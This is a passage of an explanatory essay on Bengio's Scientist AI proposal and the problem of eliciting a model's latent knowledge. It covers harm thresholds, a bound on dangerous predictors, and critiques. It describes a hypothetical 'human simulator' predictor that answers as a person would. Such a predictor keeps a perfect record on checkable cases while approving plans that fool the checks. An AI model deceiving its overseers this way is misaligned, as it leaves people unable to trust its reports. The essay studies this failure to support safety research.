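A training rule keeps the predictor separate from acting. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in its training may reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Otherwise, a predictor with influence over events could become accurate by making its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes it true by playing badly.

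Before releasing an answer, the system compares the risk of harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where p₁ is the probability of harm if it answers, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is a limit that people set. For example, suppose the diamond has a 30% chance of being lost if the system releases a plan and a 1% chance otherwise. The difference is −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75, so the system would withhold the plan if the limit were 1.

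### Does it answer the problem?

Bengio (2025) claims only a partial solution in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He says the system may omit information it has, but people can trust its confident statements, given enough data and computing power. If it can't confidently put a plan's risk below a limit, people should not carry out the plan. This rule makes sense for a vault, where doing nothing is usually safe. But if the system were too uncertain to put any complicated plan below the limit, it would be safe but of little use, and people would be tempted to raise the limit.

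The 2026 paper also offers a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Nobody has measured either number, but if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

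The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the talk, Bengio compares this to winning a game of Go by chance. With a 1% chance of a good move on each of 100 turns, the probability is 0.01^100, or 10^−200. That calculation treats the moves as independent, but a human simulator's errors all come from one rule, "answer as a person would", which gives the wrong answer about every plan that would mislead a person. If training favoured that rule, C could be very large. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in their training data or method favours it.

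That reply assumes that facts usually explain data more simply than people's beliefs do. This is plausible for a diamond, since its presence would explain the camera's picture, the guard's message and the scale's reading all at once. But the assumption resembles the complexity penalty of 2021, so it may have the same weakness when the true explanation is hard to put into human terms. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments must confirm the assumption. They also acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved", because the network could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements.

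When someone asked after the talk which part might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the statements could drift during training. The predictor might come to use "the diamond is in the vault" for something slightly different, such as "every check will find a diamond in the vault". If the diamond were gone but the checks were fooled, the predictor would then confidently answer that it was still there. Bengio suggests testing for this drift by comparing the statements' meanings with how an ordinary language model uses them. This test would probably catch a large shift, but it could easily miss one that matters only when a plan misleads people.

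Scientist AI therefore solves only part of the problem. It gives the model less reason to please people and lets it decline to answer, but people now have to trust that its sentences mean what they appear to mean and that software has sorted facts from claims correctly. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the sorting but doesn't supply a finished method. Its guarantee also depends on the data. If nothing in the data suggests that a camera can fail in a certain way, an honest predictor may approve the plan.

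Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) The impossibility theorem covers only training with no preference for factual explanations, and Scientist AI is supposed to have that preference, so the results don't prove that the design will fail. But they do mean that good answers on cases people can check would not be enough to show that the preference exists. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further and argues that the design would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents.

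### Is the worst case likely?

Many researchers doubt that the worst case will arise. Christiano and colleagues describe two versions of this view. In one, a model that answers easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly, or researchers will learn to read the model's internal activity well enough. In the other, the problem affects only systems far more capable than people, and weaker systems, which people can still supervise, will help solve it before then. ARC itself told contestants that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

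The experiments give the first version some support. Probes and activation oracles recover facts that a model's output leaves out, and nobody has shown a large model developing a human simulator on its own. Language models may well share most of our concepts because they learn from human writing, though there is less reason to expect this of a video predictor.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find another. There may be little warning because a human simulator answers correctly whenever people can check the answer. Its record would look perfect until a plan misled them, and they might not find out even then.

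They also argue that studying the worst case is useful even if nobody solves it, because each counterexample shows researchers what to measure. The counterexample about complexity, for instance, suggests training the same kind of reporter on increasingly large predictors. At each size, researchers would test it on cases where they know the diamond is gone but the picture doesn't show it. If its answers became less honest as the predictors grew, researchers would have a warning before anyone relied on the largest one.
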